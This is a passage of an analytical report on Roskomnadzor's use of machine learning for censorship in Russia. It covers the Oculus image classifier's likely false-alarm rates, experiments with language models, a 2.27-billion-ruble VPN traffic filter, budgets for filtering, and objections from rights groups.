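- precision = 190 / (190 + 1,998) = 8.7%

Oculus would flag more than ten harmless images for every prohibited one. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. All the figures below are assumed or calculated from assumptions, with recall kept at 95%:

| Share of images prohibited | Harmless images wrongly flagged | True finds a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
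|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 190 | 1,998 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 190 | 200 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 1,900 | 1,980 | 49% |

The last row could apply if the crawler collected mostly from suspicious pages, such as channels that sell drugs.

Even in the worst of these cases, Oculus would save a great deal of labour. If one employee could check 106 images a day, as the GRFC's figures for manual work seem to mean, checking the 2,188 flagged images in the first row would take about 21 people, while checking all 200,000 would take nearly 1,900. This assumes that a person still looks at each flagged image. The GRFC's annual report for 2021 describes the aim as making the system's operators more productive, which implies that they would stay. If the GRFC dropped that check, most of the images it acted on in the first row would be legal.

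### The price and the deadline

IStories found a plan to spend 445 million rubles on Oculus in 2022–2024, almost eight times the price of the contract with Eksikyushn RDC. The Moscow Times, citing Vedomosti, put the expected cost of a set of tools for finding and blocking prohibited content, including Oculus, at 1.5 billion rubles, about $20 million at the time.

When Kommersant reported the tender, an unnamed source familiar with the project told the newspaper that nobody could build such a system in four months for 58 million rubles. The GRFC announced the launch two months after the deadline. It had started in August 2022 with the algorithms chosen in the 2021 study, a mock-up and its own employees to label the data, so a contractor could plausibly have delivered a program that recognises known symbols, some typical scenes and printed text. The full annex is a much larger task, and the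 GRFC scheduled drawings, memes and actions in video for later.

The anonymous machine-learning specialist from the GRFC's expert council told IStories that it would be easy to build a simple classifier inside VKontakte that recognises the president in a picture with a meme-like caption, but that running it constantly across the whole network would take up a significant part of VKontakte's team. Covering many networks, messengers and websites would be harder still, so he doubted that the GRFC could run a reliable service.

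### Why the GRFC said it needed Oculus

The GRFC justified Oculus mainly by the growing volume of prohibited content. Its spokesperson told Vedomosti that more than 100,000 websites had been deleted or blocked in 2022, compared with 7,000 in 2021, 1,500 in 2020 and several hundred in 2019. According to TechRadar, the centre described "avalanche-like growth" in all types of prohibited information and said such content must be found before it spreads widely. It also blamed foreign websites. In a statement carried by The Jerusalem Post, it said "fakes" had spread at an unprecedented rate since the invasion began and called Oculus "our response to provocations and anti-Russian actions".

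The point about speed is reasonable if an agency has to find banned images, because people who look at about a hundred a day will usually find them too late. The growth figures are weaker evidence. Blocking rises when people post more illegal material, but also when the state bans more or searches harder, and Russia introduced several new grounds for blocking in 2022. The figures also seem too low to cover every kind of banned content, since the human rights project Network Freedoms, cited by DFRLab, counted more than 600,000 blocked web pages in 2022. They may cover only "fakes", which the spokesperson was discussing but the Oculus annex does not include.

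The war can't explain why the project began, because the GRFC had already paid for the research in 2021. It may have made Oculus more urgent, and it changed how others saw the system. The International Press Institute's *Roskomnadzor automates tracking of "extremism" and "fake news" with new surveillance systems* classed the launch as surveillance of journalists.

### After the launch

The GRFC said in February 2023 that developers would keep improving Oculus until 2025. According to DFRLab, which cites Vedomosti, the more advanced version would detect new types of violations and recognize people's postures and actions. There is no public confirmation that the GRFC finished it. The agency has not published how many images Oculus has flagged, how many of those its staff rejected or how many blocks resulted. Any of these figures would be more informative than the system's daily capacity.

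Later news about Roskomnadzor's use of AI mostly concerns projects other than Oculus. For instance, Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026) describes a machine-learning system that filters traffic on telecom networks rather than recognising what images show.

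## Language models, traffic filtering and rights groups' objections (2023–2026)

After the launch of Oculus, Roskomnadzor's interest in machine learning grew to include language models, which might read text better than its earlier classifiers, and network equipment that filters traffic without reading it. Most of the money went to the equipment.

### The 2024 register plan

According to Meduza, Kommersant reported in April 2024 that Roskomnadzor planned to use AI to maintain its register of banned information. The new tools were to become part of MIR, the planned text-monitoring system. *Roskomnadzor to Start Using AI to Search for Prohibited Information Online* (2024), www1.ru's summary of the Kommersant article, lists only tasks that were already in the 2022 plans for MIR, so the 2024 plan looks like another attempt at the same system.

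Roskomnadzor mainly promised that AI would find illegal content faster. According to www1.ru, finding it took about three hours from publication in 2023, and the target for the end of 2026 was one hour. But *RKN to Force AI to Filter Internet Traffic* (www1.ru, 2026) reports that Andrey Lipov, the head of Roskomnadzor, said in January 2026 that AI had cut the time from 48 hours to six. Six hours is longer than the three hours given for 2023, so the figures may measure different things, such as the time until a program flags a page and the time until an employee confirms the violation.

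Even a consistent figure for average detection time would be a poor measure of how much the system finds, because the average leaves out pages that no one ever detects.

Outside experts disagreed about whether the plan was practical. Evgeny Surkov of the Russian IT company Innostage expected AI to save a great deal on staff and support. Others told Kommersant that collecting and processing the content of the Russian internet takes huge computing capacity, and that only Yandex and VK have it.

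### Experiments with language models

Roskomnadzor has also experimented with large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) says Roskomnadzor confirmed this to the state news agency TASS after reports by IStories and Kommersant. The stated aim was to see what role neural networks and language models could play in controlling information the authorities regard as illegal.

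Roskomnadzor has not disclosed which language models it tried, what texts it gave them or whether they did better than the keyword dictionaries. There is no public evidence that any of them went into regular use afterwards.

The agency was understandably interested in language models. They can follow written instructions, which would spare the GRFC's overworked staff from labelling examples for every new category. If parliament banned a new kind of advertisement, an employee could describe the ban in a paragraph and use the model to check posts against it the same day. Such a model also handles slang and irony better. RSF worries that this ability could expose posts worded to escape censorship.

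The drawback is that a large language model needs far more computing per text than a small classifier. A common compromise is to use a simpler program to select suspicious texts and run the language model only on those. This would reduce false alarms, but the language model would not check any texts the simpler program had missed.

### From reading posts to judging connections

Roskomnadzor must also keep people from opening the banned pages it finds. For this it relies on TSPU ("technical means of countering threats"), devices that it installs and maintains on telecom operators' networks under the "sovereign internet" law. They can block a site, slow it down or cut off a particular type of connection. TSPU is part of ASBI, an automated system that the GRFC operates to secure the Russian segment of the internet.

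The equipment now covers nearly all Russian traffic, up from 80% in 2023, according to Jamestown's *Russia Continues Creation of Sovereign National Internet*. It uses deep packet inspection, which examines the packets that carry data as well as their destination addresses. Traditional filtering compares packets with lists of known addresses, domains and "signatures", sequences of data typical of a certain program or service.

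Blocklists need constant updating. Oleg Terlyakov, a deputy head of Roskomnadzor, said that TSPU restricts access to an average of 5,500 new addresses and domains a day, or about two million a year. Many of these may be new addresses for sites the agency has already blocked. A program that recognised a type of traffic wherever it came from would save much of this work.

Unlike the classifiers in MIR and Oculus, which judge the content of a post or picture, a traffic classifier usually can't see any words because encryption hides them. It instead measures the size of the packets, the intervals between them, the length of the connection and the ratio of incoming to outgoing data, and it also uses some facts about the server. From these it estimates how likely the connection is to be, for example, a VPN, which carries a user's traffic through an encrypted link to another server.

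Suppose one person uses a VPN to read a blocked news site, while an accountant at home uses a company VPN to open invoices. From outside, both connections may look like a long encrypted exchange with a single server. The classifier might rate each connection as 90% likely to be a VPN and be right both times, but those scores don't show which person is reading something banned.

Mistakes in traffic filtering are also harder to check. When a text classifier flags a doctor's warning about drugs, an operator can read the warning and reject the card. The operator can't read an encrypted connection, so they would have to find out who runs the server and what it is for.

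### The 2.27-billion-ruble filter

In January 2026 Forbes Russia reported that Roskomnadzor would spend 2.27 billion rubles that year on a mechanism for filtering traffic with machine learning, about 39 times the price of the Oculus development contract. In November the magazine reported that the agency had built the mechanism. The magazine's source was the "passport" of Roskomnadzor's digital transformation programme for 2026–2028, an official document setting out its projects and funding.

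The passport is good evidence that the agency considers the work complete, but it doesn't show how well the filter works. The filter uses a Russian model on Roskomnadzor's own infrastructure and supplements TSPU within ASBI. Press reports had earlier named Astra AI, a platform from the Russian software company Astra Group, but the passport doesn't name any product. Antipov (2026) adds in *Нейросеть решила, что вы используете VPN. И попробуйте теперь доказать обратное* that the filter is not a large language model and that Roskomnadzor has published no test results, accuracy figures or statistics on false alarms.

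Experts have had little information about the filter and have described it differently. In January Leonid Konik, a partner at the consultancy Comnews Research, expected it to block content by words, phrases and sentences rather than by address, and to find people who had copied or quoted that content. Because of encryption, a device in the middle of the network probably could not do this unless another system first read the pages and sent it their addresses.

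By November Konik was describing the technology more modestly. In The Moscow Times' *Роскомнадзор потратил 2 миллиарда рублей на ИИ для блокировок VPN и контента* (2026), he says the agency currently uses a neural network to analyse signatures. He calls this a basic minimum that also needs behavioural analysis and other tools, though he thinks it is enough for blocking banned websites. Dmitry Kuteinikov, an expert at RKS Global, a group that studies internet censorship, told the same outlet that the filter mainly estimates from outward signs whether someone is using a tool to get round blocks. He expects it to make all VPNs harder to use, including those that disguise their traffic.

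Antipov describes two possible designs that would explain much of this difference. In one, which Kuteinikov's description suggests, the model judges connections as they pass through the network. This takes a lot of computing power and could slow everyone's traffic. In the other, the model studies samples of traffic separately and produces new signatures, which the existing TSPU devices then apply like any others.

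The second design is cheaper, fits Konik's later account, and suits equipment that is already overloaded at times. Free Russia Forum's *Russia's Ministry of Digital Development plans to expand the capacity* (2026) reports that TSPU nodes let traffic through unfiltered when they can't handle the volume. The second design is therefore more likely for a first version, but the published evidence isn't enough to confirm it.

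### Mintsifry's 95% target

A month before the filter became public, Kommersant's *Пропускная дееспособность* (2026) reported on a draft national plan for introducing AI by 2030. Mintsifry, the ministry that oversees Roskomnadzor, had proposed using AI to make VPN blocking 95% effective. AI would analyse the features of 70% of the VPN services that the state blocks.

The ministry told Kommersant that the current draft contains no such measure, and Roskomnadzor did not reply. A source familiar with the discussions said that agencies had suggested various measures for the plan and that some might never be carried out. The headline of Век's *Минцифры не будет использовать ИИ для блокировки VPN* (2026) says that the ministry will not use AI to block VPNs, which goes further than the ministry's answer about the current draft. Four weeks later, Forbes Russia found the machine-learning filter in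 an agency's own programme, where a measure can remain even if it is dropped from the national plan.

The same source told Kommersant that "intelligent" algorithms already analyse traffic but are not AI. This is hard to reconcile with the November report, since most specialists count machine learning as a form of AI. The source may have meant older statistical methods, the new filter may not have been running yet, or officials may use a narrower definition of AI. Official statements about whether AI is blocking VPNs mean little unless they describe the method.

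### Errors, and who would bear them

The "95% effective" figure is as incomplete as the GRFC's "accuracy" figures for its dictionaries. It is probably a target for recall, meaning that the system would block 95% of VPN services. A system could reach that target by blocking almost every encrypted connection.

Kommersant's source in the network industry estimated that errors in analysis and blocking are now 5–6%, but the article doesn't make clear what this is a percentage of. Take a million connections, of which 100,000 are VPNs that the state wants to block, and assume that the filter catches 95,000 of them:

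- If 5% of all blocked connections are mistakes, the filter wrongly cuts off 5,000.
- If the filter blocks 5% of all legitimate connections, it wrongly cuts off 45,000.

The second result is nine times worse, yet both fit the phrase "5% errors". The share of VPNs in this example is invented, but the phrase would be ambiguous with any realistic share.

Kuteinikov warns that the filter could block corporate VPNs and cloud services by mistake. Alexey Lukatsky, a consultant at the Russian cybersecurity company Positive Technologies, expects AI to become a bottleneck and irritate users. A source in the IT industry told Kommersant that AI would probably block a larger share of VPNs but would also cause many false alarms, especially early in training. After one such error, a company's employees could lose access to their work systems without knowing why.

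Kommersant's network-industry source suggests reducing these errors by using the model only as a first filter. The model would flag suspicious servers, and the agency would block an address only after a separate check confirmed that the server offers a VPN service. Like the GRFC's manual check of flagged posts, this step would slow the process, and nobody outside the agency knows whether the new filter includes it.

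### The budget for filtering

According to Meduza's *Russia to double spending on internet traffic blocking and filtering* (2026), the draft budget gives the GRFC nearly 60 billion rubles for ASBI over the next three years. Two years earlier, the government had planned 32 billion for the same period. The finance and digital ministries did not explain the increase to Forbes Russia.

Experts attribute it largely to hardware. Traffic is growing, processors and memory are getting more expensive, and sanctions make imported parts harder to get. Alexey Amelkin, who heads an association of telecom operators, added that operators in the occupied territories of Ukraine still have to install TSPU. He mentioned AI only as a possible further expense.

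AI also appears to be the smaller part of the spending for 2026. The agency's programme allocates 2.27 billion rubles to the machine-learning filter and almost 10.2 billion to installing and upgrading TSPU. Mintsifry wants to increase the equipment's capacity 2.5 times by 2030, to 954 terabits per second. Experts cited by Век say that detecting VPNs with AI would also need separate infrastructure to store traffic data, train and retrain the models, and send updates to the filtering nodes.

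CNews's *Как власти потратят триллион на ИТ, медиа и связь* (2026) reports a different total of 99 billion rubles for Roskomnadzor in 2027–2029, including 68 billion for maintaining internet control systems. The 68 billion may include systems other than ASBI, but the reports don't explain the difference. None of these sums is a budget for AI.

### What the rights groups object to

Rights groups have criticised these systems for different reasons, and only some of their objections are about AI.

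Of the rights groups' objections, RSF's is the most clearly about the technology. Its head of technology, Vincent Berthier, said of Roskomnadzor's censorship: "Assisted by AI, it could become unstoppable." RSF wants democratic governments to make AI developers check who their state customers are, audit how those customers use the products and cut them off if they find abuse. These measures could stop a censor from using a commercial model that runs on a foreign company's servers. They would do little about the new traffic filter, which uses a Russian model on Roskomnadzor's own machines, or about models that anyone can download.

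Roskomnadzor's confirmation to TASS came before RSF's statement, so it was not a reply to it. The agency described the targets as illegal information, whereas RSF complains that much of what Russia makes illegal is reliable news.

In its alert on Oculus, the International Press Institute objects to the surveillance of journalists, whatever method the program uses. The GRFC justifies Oculus by citing the rapid growth of prohibited content, which explains why the agency wanted automation but doesn't address its effect on reporters.

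Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025) is mainly about state control of the network and the secrecy around it. It criticises regional internet shutdowns, measures against VPNs, and blocking and slowdowns that the authorities impose without transparency. AI is secondary in the report because TSPU could do all of this before the machine-learning filter existed.

Roskomnadzor usually defends such restrictions as law enforcement or consumer protection. When it slowed Telegram in February 2026, it said the messenger had broken Russian law by failing to fight fraud and protect users' personal data, according to *Russia's Telegram throttling another step toward total information control* (2026) by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ). CPJ called the slowdown a deliberate escalation in a campaign against independent information. Fraud on messengers is a real problem,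 but slowing the whole service also affects every news channel on it.

Freedom House mostly criticises the laws. Its country report describes bans on the "international LGBT movement" and on information about VPNs, which would restrict speech even if Roskomnadzor did not use computers to enforce them. The agency can fairly answer that it didn't pass these laws and that other bodies make many of the blocking decisions. This answer defends the agency's role more than the laws, and it is weaker where Roskomnadzor chooses the tools and keeps their rules secret.

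### Which objections depend on errors

Greater accuracy would almost completely resolve the businesses' complaint. If the filter could reliably distinguish a company's VPN from the services the state wants to block, the company's accountant would keep her connection. Accuracy would also help people whose harmless posts a classifier mistakes for drug advertisements or suicide instructions.

It would not help people whose posts really fall under a ban. Roskomnadzor blocked 1.289 million pages in 2025, 59% more than in 2024, according to its own figures, reported in The Moscow Times' *Russia Blocks Record 1.3M Web Pages in 2025* (2026). The last column is calculated from these figures.

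| Category | Blocked in 2025 | Increase on 2024 | Share of all blocked pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 229,300 | 80% | 18% |
| LGBTQ+ themes | 170,300 | 269% | 13% |
| Child pornography | 155,600 | 131% | 12% |
| Tools for bypassing restrictions | over 93,000 | 1,235% | 7% |
| Alcohol sales | over 18,700 | 190% | 1% |

The agency's case is strongest for child pornography, where a more accurate classifier would remove more abuse material and fewer innocent pictures. But Roskomnadzor blocked even more pages on LGBTQ+ themes. A perfect classifier would find every LGBTQ+ page that Russian law forbids, which would make matters worse for Freedom House. It would also make matters worse for RSF, which already assumes in its objection that the technology works. As with the GRFC's earlier blocking figures, the growth in blocking doesn't show how much AI contributed.

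The International Press Institute's objection would also apply to an accurate system, because it would still monitor journalists. For war "fakes", it is unclear what accuracy would mean. If the labels treat every report of civilian deaths as false, a program that matches them perfectly will flag every true report of those deaths.

Secrecy would remain a problem because outsiders can't know that a system is accurate unless the agency publishes its errors or lets someone else test it. Secrecy also makes individual mistakes harder to correct. The owner of a blocked page can at least learn which page caused the block, delete the material and ask for access to be restored. But a company whose VPN stops working may not know whether the cause is the filter or a technical fault, because Roskomnadzor, as Antipov notes, doesn't disclose the full list of protocols it blocks or how it detects them.
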